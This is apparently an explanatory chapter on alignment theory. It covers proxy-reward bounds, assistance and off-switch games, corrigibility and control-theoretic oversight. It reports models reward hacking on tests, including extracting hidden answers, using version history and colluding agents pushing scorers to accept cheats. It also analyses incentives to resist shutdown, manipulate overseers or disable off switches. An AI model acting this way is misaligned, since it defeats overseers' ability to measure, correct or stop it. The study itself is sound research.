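They also need a measure of what the agent can bring about. An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which an agent that knows its environment can produce that outcome, averaged over the environments it might turn out to be in. Let *p* be the attainability of the most attainable outcome, and let *q* be the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the reward obtained there. The theorem states that a proxy on which the agent reaches the threshold must contain at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

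(1/*p*) × [*V*† log₂(*V*†/*q*) + (1 − *V*†) log₂((1 − *V*†)/(1 − *q*))]

The part in square brackets is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one landing heads with probability *V*† and the other with probability *q*.

A simplified case shows where the two factors come from. Suppose there are a million long lists of outcomes, and 1% of the outcomes are safe. The environment will let the agent reach the outcomes on only one list, and the designers do not know which. The agent will pick the outcome on that list with the highest proxy reward. For its choice to be safe half the time instead of 1% of the time, the designers have to supply about 2.33 bits of information per list on average. Knowing which outcomes are safe on one list doesn't help them identify the safe ones on any other, so they need about 2.33 million bits in total.

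The minimum of 2.3 million bits is less than 300 kilobytes, about the size of a plain-text file of 50,000 words. It would be harder to supply as human feedback, because a choice between two answers conveys at most one bit. The designers would need at least 2.3 million comparisons, about 26 times as many as Gao and colleagues used to train most of their proxies. A large developer could probably afford that, but meeting the minimum does not make a proxy safe.

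Marklund and colleagues call the required amount of information prohibitive, which takes much smaller values of *p*. With the threshold kept at 0.5, the formula gives:

| Baseline term *q* | Attainability *p* | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | one in a million | 0.29 megabytes |
| 0.000001 | one in a million | 1.1 megabytes |
| 0.01 | one in a billion | 291 megabytes |
| 0.01 | one in a trillion | 291 gigabytes |

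Making *q* ten thousand times smaller only roughly quadruples the bound, while making *p* a thousand times smaller multiplies it by a thousand.

Marklund and colleagues reach a far larger figure for the coding agent. An outcome there is the whole future record of prompts, data and logs, which might take terabytes to specify. They suggest that the designers may need to list millions or billions of safe outcomes in case most prove unattainable. But the bound concerns the bits needed to identify some safe outcome, which can be far fewer than the bits needed to write one out in full. If one outcome in a hundred is safe, identifying a safe one takes about seven bits, however long the logs are. It would take terabytes only if safe outcomes were almost unimaginably rare.

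### When similar outcomes have similar rewards

The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so that learning the reward of one outcome reveals nothing about the others. This is rarely true of outcomes people care about. For example, if the company objects to losing its customer records on a Monday, we can infer that it would also object to losing them on a Tuesday.

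Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and extend the theorem to address it. They sort outcomes into groups, where outcomes in the same group share a reward and rewards are independent between groups. The bound keeps the same form, but *p* becomes the attainability of the most attainable group. They then argue that grouping may hardly raise *p*. If the environment is deterministic and similar outcomes are either all attainable or all unattainable, a group is no easier to reach than any of its members.

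That last condition matters a lot because the group "every customer record intact at the end of the year" contains a vast number of possible logs, and the agent needs to be able to reach only one of them. Suppose a group has a million members, and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The chance that at least one is attainable is then about 63%, and the minimum falls from 2.3 million bits to about 4. Real outcomes presumably lie between these extremes. Marklund and colleagues say that their groups are unlikely ever to fit exactly, and they leave a fuller treatment of generalisation to future work.

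The theorem also assumes that knowing which outcomes are attainable gives no information about which are good. The paper's own grid example makes this doubtful. If the agent does nothing, the grid keeps running as it does today, which is both easy to attain and acceptable. Designers can use that connection by penalising large departures from present practice. The theorem establishes that better capabilities can turn a harmless flaw in an objective into a catastrophic one, but not that designers of real systems would need a prohibitive amount of information.

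### Goldilocks' Law

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, Goldilocks' Law. They limit the agent's capability by having it maximise λ times its expected proxy reward, minus the KL divergence from a reference policy, which is an even mixture of the best uninformed policies. Dividing this objective by λ gives the RLHF objective with β = 1/λ, so a small λ corresponds to a strong KL penalty.

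They show that some proxy and some positive λ give an expected true value above *V*₀, however few bits the designers can supply, provided only that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in how well they turn out. In the proof, the proxy is a small multiple of the true reward plus random noise, and the expected true value starts to rise as soon as λ rises above zero. Very weak optimisation of a very noisy proxy therefore helps on average.

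The theorem does not give the size of the improvement or a method for finding the value of λ at which further optimisation starts to do harm. Gao and colleagues found curves with the same rise and fall, but could locate the peak only because they had a gold score to check against.

Limiting an agent's capability also limits its usefulness. Designers have other options, such as training against the worst of several plausible rewards or updating the reward as they watch the agent act. Marklund and colleagues favour investigating updates, since their theorem covers only objectives that designers fix in advance. They also note that developers usually stop training early and then freeze the model, so a deployed model is not explicitly maximising anything. They leave to future research the question of whether it may still behave as if it were.

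### Cheating in 2026

A pass on an automatic test is a proxy for doing the task, and a model that cheats gets a high *M* with a low *G*. Tests of current models therefore give some idea of how often a high score accompanies a poor result. They are not direct evidence of over-optimisation in training, because the test scores are usually not the rewards developers trained on.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that cheating can make a model's capability almost impossible to measure. In June it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find its time horizon, the length of task (in working time for a skilled person) that the model completes half the time. In one task, the model cheated by extracting hidden source code that set out the expected answer. Counting cheating as failure gave an estimate of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours), counting it as success gave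 over 270 hours, and leaving out the attempts with cheating gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours). METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. OpenAI had to approve the published account, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

In July, OpenAI agents under evaluation worked together for days on getting the scorer to accept cheats, according to Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators behind METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

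Cheating rates can fall as well as rise as models become more capable. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, examined 3,810 attempts that had passed automatic tests. They counted a pass as reward hacking only if the record showed a way around the task, a deliberate choice to use it and a connection to the grade. Among the SWE-Bench Pro software engineering tasks that each model passed, the share with at least one such violation rose from 24% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 to 73% for Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. For OpenAI's models, it rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to 0% for GPT-6 Astra. A common method was to look up the reference solution in the project's version history.

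Part of the fall comes from how Luo and colleagues calculated the rates, because a task drops out of the count if a model stops cheating on it and fails. But Fable 5 had cheated on 67% of the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed, so most of the difference remains. The test conditions also varied between models, and Luo and colleagues treat the comparison as descriptive. On another set of tasks, Terminal-Bench 2.1, the rate was low but rose from 1.5% for Fable 5 to 3.0% for Fable 5.1.

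Results from other tests vary just as widely. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports exploit rates, mostly for older models, from 0% (Claude Opus 4.5) to 13.9%. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, reports cheating rates from 21% to 76% for seven agents. Telling the agents to produce a valid result lowered the average by only about 6 percentage points, and one model cheated more often when told this. *CheatBench* (2026), which covers mathematics, office work, coding and other fields, finds that current frontier models still have a high propensity to cheat. The rates depend heavily on which shortcuts a test offers and how researchers detect cheating. Detection methods remain underdeveloped, according to *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026).

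The 0% rate for GPT-6 Astra could reflect honest work or better concealment. In its June evaluation, METR took some comfort from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies. METR added that it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, since they might have learned to evade detection. Luo and colleagues judged the models by their recorded actions and submissions rather than their explanations, which makes concealment harder but does not rule it out.

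## An agent that is unsure of its objective

Designers usually fix a proxy reward before the agent starts to optimise it, so the reward continues to omit anything they forgot. They could instead have the agent keep a probability distribution over what people might want and update it by observing what people do. The agent still optimises, but it averages over possible objectives as well as possible situations. Russell objects to the "standard model" because it requires a complete objective at the start. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he sets out this alternative as three principles: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

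### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the idea a mathematical form. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from someone's behaviour. The cooperative version, which researchers now usually call an assistance game, has two players, a human and a robot. It consists of:

- a set of states of the world, and a set of actions for each player
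- the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions
- a set of possible objectives, of which only the human knows the true one, θ
- a reward that depends on the state, both actions and θ, and that both players receive
- a probability distribution over starting states and objectives, which both players know
- a discount factor.

The best pair of policies maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards. Because the players share a reward, the human gains by teaching and the robot by learning, although the rules don't require either.

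Suppose a robot watches a woman make two items of stationery and then makes some itself. It can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. She values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, where θ is 0.52, but the robot doesn't know θ. If she ignores the robot, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot learns only that she prefers paperclips, so it makes 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each, her items are worth 1.00, but the robot infers that she values them about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.04 on her own items and gains 3.2 on the robot's. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act as if no robot were watching, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this is generally not the best way for them to act.

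Finding the best pair of policies is also provably equivalent to a planning problem for a single agent that cannot see part of the state. The robot only needs to remember its current probabilities for θ. This makes the problem exponentially easier than most games with hidden information, though it is still hard.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used a very small assistance game to examine when a robot has an incentive to let a person switch it off. Suppose the company's agent is considering whether to delete a batch of old files. Deletion is worth +10 if nobody needs them and −10 if somebody does, and the agent gives these cases probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. It has three options:

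- Delete the files at once, bypassing the engineer. The expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- Propose the deletion and wait, so that the engineer can either allow it or switch the agent off. If she always decides correctly, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse for the agent than acting immediately or switching itself off, and is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad. This holds even though the agent has no built-in rule about off switches. Deferring helps because the human's decision depends on whether the action is good. If a random event such as lightning operated the switch, deferring could never beat the better of the other two options.

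Now suppose that the engineer makes the wrong decision with probability *p*, whether or not anyone needs the files. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *p*) − 0.4 × 10 × *p*, or 6 − 10*p*, which beats acting at once only if *p* is below 0.4. The limit falls as the agent becomes more confident:

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a faultless human | Deferring is better if the human errs less often than |
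|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 0.999 | 9.98 | 9.99 | 0.1% |

In this example, the limit equals the agent's probability of being wrong, so the agent defers only to someone who errs less often than it expects to err itself.

A constant error rate is a harsh assumption, since people probably take more care when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a person who errs mostly in unimportant decisions, and find a similar trade-off between the agent's uncertainty and the person's reliability. They also point out that an agent sometimes shouldn't defer. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, and shows that the robot's choice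 depends on just five statistics. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, also allow for human error and conclude that an AI system will refrain from disabling its off switch only if it is uncertain about the human's utility.

Designers can't solve the problem by making the agent as unsure as possible, because it also has to work out which action to propose. In the simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the agent produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Exaggerating its uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer but reduced the value it produced, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

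### Deference that wears off

An agent that learns what people want therefore has less and less reason to consult them. If it is 99% sure that deleting the files is right, an engineer who errs 2% of the time isn't worth asking. This conclusion is sensible when the agent's confidence is justified, but an overconfident agent would reach it too.

*Fully updated deference*, an essay setting out a position held at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that the problem starts well before the agent is confident. The off-switch game leaves out the option of preventing shutdown in order to learn as much as possible about the objective before acting. In the example with the files, deferring to an engineer who errs 5% of the time is worth 5.5. If the agent could instead disable the switch and study the company's records until its own judgement was wrong only 1% of the time, it could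 expect 5.9. An agent that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown while it is still only 60% sure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the gap, noting that in their model the human's decision is the only source of information about the objective.

One possible repair is to make the agent believe that it can't learn the objective by watching people. But then it would also learn nothing from an attempt to switch it off, so it would lose its reason to defer. It would behave as if its objective were the fixed average of the possible objectives.

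The company also prefers 5.9 to 5.5, so an agent that learns first and acts later does no harm if it learns the right thing. The objection holds only if the agent might learn to pursue something people do not want.

### When the prior leaves out the truth

That can happen if the agent's prior (its initial probabilities) gives the true objective a probability of zero. Bayes' rule updates each probability by multiplying it by how well the hypothesis fits the evidence, so a probability of zero never changes.

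Suppose the company's agent considers only two objectives, reliability and low cost, and gives each a probability of one half. It plans to move customer records to another provider, which is worth 10 under the first objective and 5 under the second. The move's true value is −10 because it would breach the customers' privacy, which neither objective includes. The engineer tries to stop the move. Under either objective this would be a mistake, and she was 5% likely to make it under both, so the agent's beliefs don't change. It still values going ahead at 7.5 and deferring at about 7.1.

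*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes how an agent could get into this position by modifying itself. It might discard the features it needs to represent consent or harm because they seem unnecessary for earning reward. Corrections about consent would then look like noise or isolated exceptions.

A programming error can have the same effect. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which an agent is unsure whether a parameter θ is 0 or 1, each with probability one half. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ and a safe one is worth 1. One agent in ten has a sign error and uses 2 + 52θ instead. This agent is uncertain about θ but not about its formula, which gives the risky action a value of at least 2 whatever θ is. It therefore takes that action regardless of what the human recommends, and it ignores an instruction to shut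 down. There is a 5% chance that the agent has the error and θ is 1, in which case the result is −50. This contributes −2.5 to the expected value of the game. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, no human strategy can make the expected value positive.

Testing the agent's model before trusting it helps only if the test can detect the relevant errors. Carey considers an agent that follows human suggestions for a while and takes over only if its model predicts those suggestions accurately. If a bug makes the agent treat shutting down and carrying on as the same action, it can pass the test perfectly and still never shut down.

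Stuart Russell and MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky debated these problems in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Russell replied that "do nothing, keep observing" is itself an action in the off-switch game. He argued that an agent has a reason to ask if it isn't sure people would allow it to keep observing, and that people have no reason to object if observing is guaranteed to be harmless. This reply is convincing when the human is rational, but an engineer who sometimes refuses wrongly gives the agent a reason not to ask, as in the example with the files.

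Russell also argued that the agent could become certain of a terrible objective only if the designers had given every better one a probability of zero. He added that even if the prior excluded the true objective, an agent with an objective close enough to give people 99.9% of the value would probably still leave them far better off than their own unaided efforts. Yudkowsky answered that an agent stops investigating when it expects no more useful evidence, which may be long before it is certain. He thought any learning rule people currently know how to state would lead the agent to an objective far from human values. He agreed that a rule for learning human values could be much simpler than a full description of them, but said this would help to build an agent nobody needs to correct, not one that accepts correction.

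Russell's 99.9% measures how good the outcome is, but designers can directly check only how closely the agent's objectives resemble what they want. Marklund and colleagues' electricity-grid agent had an objective that looked reasonable, yet optimising it led to disaster. Russell himself, summarising the theory, says that a robot solving an assistance game is guaranteed not to make people worse off only under certain assumptions about the prior. Nobody has shown how to satisfy those assumptions for an agent with a wide range of tasks.

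An agent can also be temporarily impossible to correct even if its prior includes the true objective. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot who take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes, A or B. At one point, A needs a block at the side, while B allows one at the side or on top. The robot assumes that the person picks at random among the moves that suit her goal, so a block at the side is twice as likely under A as under B. Suppose she wants A and places a block at the side. If the robot initially gave A a probability of 25%, it raises this to 40%, still considers B more likely and completes the wrong shape. The person can't prevent this if the robot initially gives B a probability of more than two thirds.

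Their remedy is for the robot to assume that she chooses her moves to be understood. If she wanted B, she would have put the block on top, since that would have ruled out A, so a block at the side indicates A. Lazarski and Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning is enough in a class of games where people can signal each goal with a distinct action. It works whatever probabilities the robot starts with, as long as it considers the person's goal possible.

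### Making correction a separate requirement

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, despite default incentives to resist. They doubted that uncertainty about its objective would be enough to make an agent corrigible. In their example, programmers tell an agent to maximise people's internal satisfaction and expect to correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. The agent would want to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist if the programmers tried to turn it off to stop it drugging people.

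They therefore looked for a utility function that makes an agent respond properly to a shutdown button. The function should give the agent an incentive to shut down when someone presses the button, but no incentive to prevent or cause a press. Any agents that the agent builds should also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, the agent should pursue its normal goal.

The obvious approach is to reward the agent for its normal goal if nobody presses the button, and for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose normal operation is worth 10 and the chance of a press is 30%. The agent can manipulate people to reduce that chance to zero or raise it to 90%, and either kind of manipulation makes normal operation worth 9. Its expected rewards are:

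| Reward for shutting down | Leave people alone | Prevent a press | Provoke a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 13 | 9 | 18.9 |

If the reward for shutting down is too low, the agent prevents people from pressing the shutdown button, and if it is too high, the agent gets them to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming. Soares and colleagues prove both results for this kind of manipulation. Setting the reward equal to the value of normal operation removes both incentives. This is a form of utility indifference, which Armstrong introduced in *Utility indifference* (2010) with the example of a person whose finger is on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI system that misbehaves.

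Indifference is fragile because any small advantage can give the agent a reason to bypass the button. Carey notes that the agent might find another use for the button's hardware. If that use were worth 0.1, bypassing the button would be worth 10.1 and leaving it alone 10. An indifferent agent also has no reason to keep the button working or to give one to the agents it builds. According to Soares and colleagues, penalties for deception don't remove the underlying incentive, because the agent still gains by finding forms of manipulation that the penalties don't cover.

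Later proposals change different parts of the design:

- *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes making shutdown the agent's goal, so that an agent that escapes human control would turn itself off. It might also manipulate people into shutting it down, which the paper considers a less serious problem than Soares and colleagues did.
- *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the choice between acting and asking to many steps. The incentive to ask comes from rewards the agent learns, not from uncertainty about what people want, so designers have to get those rewards right.
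- Thornley's proposal relies on incomplete preferences. Roughly, the agent has no preference between being shut down earlier and later, so it has no reason to pay to change the time. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, notes that such an agent falls outside his argument that goal-directed systems have an incentive to weaken human control.

Clark's argument concerns agents that treat their objective as settled and see no value in being corrected, so the possibility of a human override is only a disadvantage to them. An agent that correctly aims at human welfare has no reason to destroy humanity, but it may still gain by influencing the few people who can override it, so that they never do. If Clark is right, good goals don't guarantee that people stay in charge. He accepts that researchers dispute how common settled goals are, and that the incentive reverses for an agent that is uncertain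 of its objective and expects people to correct it well.

A shutdown mechanism that doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs would still work when those beliefs are wrong. In Carey's game, programming the agent to obey every shutdown instruction raises the best achievable expected value from below zero to 0.9. The human orders the safe action and then shutdown, which yields 1 from a working agent and 0 from a faulty one. This fails if the agent can avoid the situations in which the instruction works. Carey recommends attaching a small shutdown module, with code that people can verify, to an agent that has a slight incentive to preserve it. He thinks an assistance game could accommodate such a module. This combination seems more promising than relying on uncertainty alone, but it still requires an incentive that persists despite errors in the rest of the agent.

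### AssistanceZero

For years, assistance games were too hard to solve at any useful size. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) reduced the complexity of solving them by an exponential factor in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, but later experiments still used fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals in *AssistanceZero*.

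In one game based on Minecraft, a person and an assistant build a house in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks. Only the person can see the plan. Both receive +1 for each correct change to a block and −1 for each incorrect one, whoever makes it. An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learned to build almost nothing because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong.

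AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. The program then uses these predictions to simulate possible sequences of moves, much as AlphaZero does in chess and Go. Laidlaw and colleagues tested it on houses that were not in the training set, with a simulated human trained to imitate real players:

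| Assistant | House completed | Human building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27% |

The method also needs a good model of the human. Models based on the assumption that people maximise their reward built much faster than real players and predicted the players' actions poorly. The most useful model combined planning with imitation of real players, using just 18 recorded sessions with five people. With that model as the partner, AssistanceZero reduced human actions from 245 to 179, while an assistant trained to imitate a human expert reduced them only to 241.

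Human players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. When a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero often removed the rest.

These results show that an assistance game can be tractable even with a huge number of possible goals. The experiment doesn't test the harder problem of a missing objective, because every goal is an arrangement of blocks that the network can represent, and the reward measures progress towards it exactly. It also had no off switch and no comparison with full RLHF, which Laidlaw and colleagues found difficult to apply to the game.

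They suggest extending the method to language models by treating messages as actions and task descriptions as the hidden goals. One model would play the user and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions when a request was unclear, and if it fooled the user, it would still get a low reward if the judge detected the deception. But the judge's score would again be a proxy reward, and training could teach the assistant to exploit the judge's mistakes.

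## Alignment as control of a dynamical system

An assistance game gives an agent a reason to accept correction, but that is not enough if the correction comes too late, is too strong or acts on the wrong thing. Control engineers study these problems.

Engineers describe a plant with two equations:

*x*(*t* + 1) = *f*(*x*(*t*), *u*(*t*), *w*(*t*))

*y*(*t*) = *h*(*x*(*t*))

Here *x* is the state, *u* the input, *w* the disturbance and *y* the output. The function *f* gives the next state, and *h* gives the sensor readings.

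| Term | Meaning | Counterpart for the company's agent |
|---|---|---|
| State | Everything about the present that affects how the plant will respond from now on | The agent's working text and memory files, and the condition of the servers |
| Input | What the controller can change | Instructions, permissions and approvals |
| Output | What the controller can measure | Logs, alarms and the agent's messages |
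| Disturbance | An influence the controller does not choose | Disk failures, odd requests, randomness in the model's answers |
| Feedback | Using past outputs to choose the next input | An engineer reads the log and tightens a permission |
| Stability | Small deviations stay small or die out | One bad shortcut does not become a habit |
| Controllability | Some sequence of inputs can move the state from any value to any other | Some instructions would lead the agent into any behaviour at all |
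| Observability | The outputs are enough to work out the state | The logs reveal what the agent is really doing |

Engineers call control without feedback open-loop. A heating timer is open-loop because it switches the heating on at six however warm the room is. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) also classes prompt writing as open-loop. But a user who reads each answer and adjusts the next request is providing feedback.

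A stable system can be useless, as Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues (2026) show in *Deep learning from a control vantage point*. They passed a sentence through GPT-2 XL, an older language model, and repeatedly fed the output of its last layer back into its first. After four passes, every position in the text had converged on the word "The".

Nosrati and colleagues call a language model output-controllable if, for any starting text and any target output, some prompt makes the model produce that output. This would include outputs that the designers want to rule out, so controllability in this sense can be dangerous. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI safety, instead uses "controllability" to mean that a deployed system yields when someone with authority halts, overrides or redirects it. A model would be highly controllable in the first sense but barely in the second if a stranger could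 steer its output with a cleverly worded prompt but its operator could not make it stop.

### Four possible plants

"The AI system" can mean at least four different plants, and a result about one of them may not hold for the others.

During training, the plant is the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Their values are the state, each update is an input, and test scores are the output. The random choice of training examples acts as a disturbance.

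While the model generates text, its weights stay fixed and the state is the text so far. At each step, either the controller inserts a token (a word or part of a word) or the model produces one. Nosrati and colleagues use this system to define a measurable kind of controllability. Given a collection of starting texts, each paired with a target output, the model is *k*–ε controllable if at least a fraction 1 − ε of the pairs have a prompt of at most *k* tokens that produces the target. They also report a theorem about a single self-attention layer, the component that mixes information between tokens. A target is unreachable if the fixed text moves the layer's output more than a certain distance from it, and that distance grows in proportion to *k*, so longer prompts can reach more outputs. For the company, this suggests that an attacker who can insert a page of text into an error log has more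 influence than one who can insert only a line, although the theorem does not cover a whole model.

A third plant consists of a person and an AI system that influence each other. Its state includes what the person believes and wants. The system that converted Bob to conspiracy theories raised its score by changing this part of the state. A conversation can also be unstable even when the model's weights are fixed, for example if the user's confidence and the model's agreement keep reinforcing each other.

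The largest plant is a society that uses AI. Its outputs include accident reports and employment figures, its inputs include laws and audits, and its state changes partly because people respond to the measurements.

The weights can be the state, a fixed part of the plant or the input, depending on the choice of plant. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues treat the signals passing through a network as the state, layer depth as time and the weights as the input, which makes training an open-loop design problem.

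### When oversight comes late

Suppose *x* measures how far the company's agent departs from the right degree of boldness. A positive value means it acts without approval too often, and a negative value means it asks for approval it does not need. The agent consults records of its own past work to decide what is normal, so a deviation feeds on itself and grows by 20% a week. Each week, the engineers apply a correction *u*:

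*x*(*t* + 1) = 1.2·*x*(*t*) + *u*(*t*)

They set *u* to −0.7 times the last deviation they have seen. If that is this week's deviation, next week's is 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5 times as large. If their audit reports arrive late, they are correcting a deviation that has since changed. The table starts from a deviation of 1, with no earlier deviation.

| Week | No delay | One week late | Two weeks late |
|---|---|---|---|
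| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.74 | 1.44 |
| 5 | 0.03 | −0.59 | −0.54 |
| 8 | 0.00 | 0.21 | −1.92 |
| 13 | 0.00 | −0.14 | 2.78 |
| 19 | 0.00 | 0.01 | −4.00 |

With a two-week delay, the engineers seem to succeed at first, and the deviation falls to 0.39 by week 4. But in week 4 they are correcting for week 2's deviation of 1.44, which makes the agent too timid. They keep tightening in weeks 5 and 6 because their reports, from weeks 3 and 4, still show a bold agent. Each swing is about 1.4 times as large as the one before.

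Correcting harder, the obvious response to growing swings, makes them worse because the engineers are correcting at the wrong time, and a larger correction overshoots further. The next table lists the corrections, as fractions of the last observed deviation, that would make the deviation die out.

| Delay in weeks | Fractions that work |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 to 2.2 |
| 1 | 0.2 to 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.2 to 0.57 |
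| 3 | 0.2 to 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.2 to 0.27 |
| 5 or more | none |

A correction below 0.2 is too weak to offset the growth. The upper limit falls as the delay gets longer, until no fraction works. In general, if a deviation grows by a factor *a* at each step and the overseer sees it *d* steps late, correcting by a fixed fraction can work only if *a* is less than 1 + 1/*d*. If a deviation doubles every week, this kind of rule fails with a delay of one week.

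With a two-week delay, the engineers could correct by 0.4 instead of 0.7, or get their reports sooner. If they know the growth factor and remember their own recent corrections, they could also calculate the current deviation and correct that instead of the reported one. The deviation then climbs to 1.44 before the first report arrives, and halves every week from then on. This works only as well as their model of the agent. The growth factor of 1.2 is invented, and for a real agent they would have to estimate it.

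### Perrier's case for formal control

Engineers can use calculations like these to predict which corrections will work. Perrier argues that alignment research seldom provides anything comparable. Evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) provide evidence about the conditions tested, but don't prove how a model will behave in a wider range of conditions. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, similarly calls methods such as RLHF "empirically effective but theoretically fragile".

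Perrier proposes organising the subject with an Alignment Control Stack of ten layers: physical infrastructure, system software, AI framework, model architecture, training process, behavioural output, interpretability, preference and reward, multi-agent and social interaction, and societal impact. Each layer has its own measurements and controls. Engineers can measure a chip's temperature and lower its clock speed, or measure how toxic a model's output is and filter it. At the top layer, governments can monitor incidents and pass laws. Ideally, the controller at each layer would guarantee that behaviour stays within some range, so that the designers of the next layer could treat everything below as a plant they understand.

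The stack helps identify interactions between layers, such as a careless data pipeline that undermines a good output filter. It is less convincing as a chain of guarantees. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, mostly measures other layers, while the preference and reward layer is largely about choosing the target. Perrier describes the controls at the top layer as mainly human institutions, and nobody has equations for how those institutions change over time.

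To show how a guarantee could link two layers, Perrier gives a toy model of training and behaviour:

*w*(*t* + 1) = *w*(*t*) − *u*(*t*) + ξ(*t*)

*y*(*t*) = *c*·*w*(*t*) + *v*(*t*)

Here *w* is the list of weights, *u* is the update and *y* is a score for the model's behaviour. *c* lists how much each weight contributes to the score, ξ is training noise and *v* is measurement noise. The controller minimises the average of a sum of squares that penalises deviation from the target score, large weights and large updates.

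This kind of problem, called linear-quadratic-Gaussian control, has a known optimal solution. A Kalman filter estimates the weights by combining a prediction with the latest score, and the controller applies a correction proportional to the estimate. According to the separation principle, the combination is optimal even if the two parts are designed separately.

The simplest case has one weight, measured as a distance from its target, and a score equal to that distance plus noise. The best controller takes smaller steps when corrections carry a larger penalty. It removes 62% of the estimated deviation at each step if deviations and corrections are penalised equally, and 27% if the penalty on corrections is ten times as large. By the same formula, the filter takes smaller steps when measurements are noisier. It moves its estimate 62% of the way towards the value indicated by a new score when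 both kinds of noise have the same variance, and 27% of the way when the measurement noise has ten times the variance.

The linear model relies on assumptions that large networks break:

- Changing a weight has the same effect on the score whatever the other weights are, and somebody knows that effect in advance. In a real network, the effect of one weight depends on the others.
- The noise is normally distributed and does not depend on what the controller does. Optimising against a proxy tends to break this assumption, because it selects for errors in the score.
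- Missing the target by the same amount in either direction is equally bad. Perrier's example of a target is a toxicity score at or below some limit, yet a squared penalty also punishes a model for being less toxic than the limit.

A single score also gives very little information about the weights. In the toy model, *y* depends on only one combination of them, so changes in every other direction do not affect it. Unless the training noise is confined to one direction, uncertainty about the unobserved directions keeps growing, and the equation Perrier gives for the filter's steady state has no solution. Observing every direction would take as many independent scores as there are weights, or billions for a large model.

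Perrier calls the model a toy and anticipates the objection that real systems are too complex. He replies that engineers developed stochastic and robust control for systems they do not fully understand, and that even an approximate model can give useful bounds on risk. This is a fair defence of the tools, but the paper does not derive such a bound for any actual language model, so its case relies on what control theory has achieved elsewhere.

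### RLHF as a feedback loop

Two surveys published in 2026 describe RLHF as a control loop. Nosrati and colleagues treat the language model as the system, human feedback as the signal and the reinforcement learning algorithm as the controller. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues say that the signal comes from the reward model.

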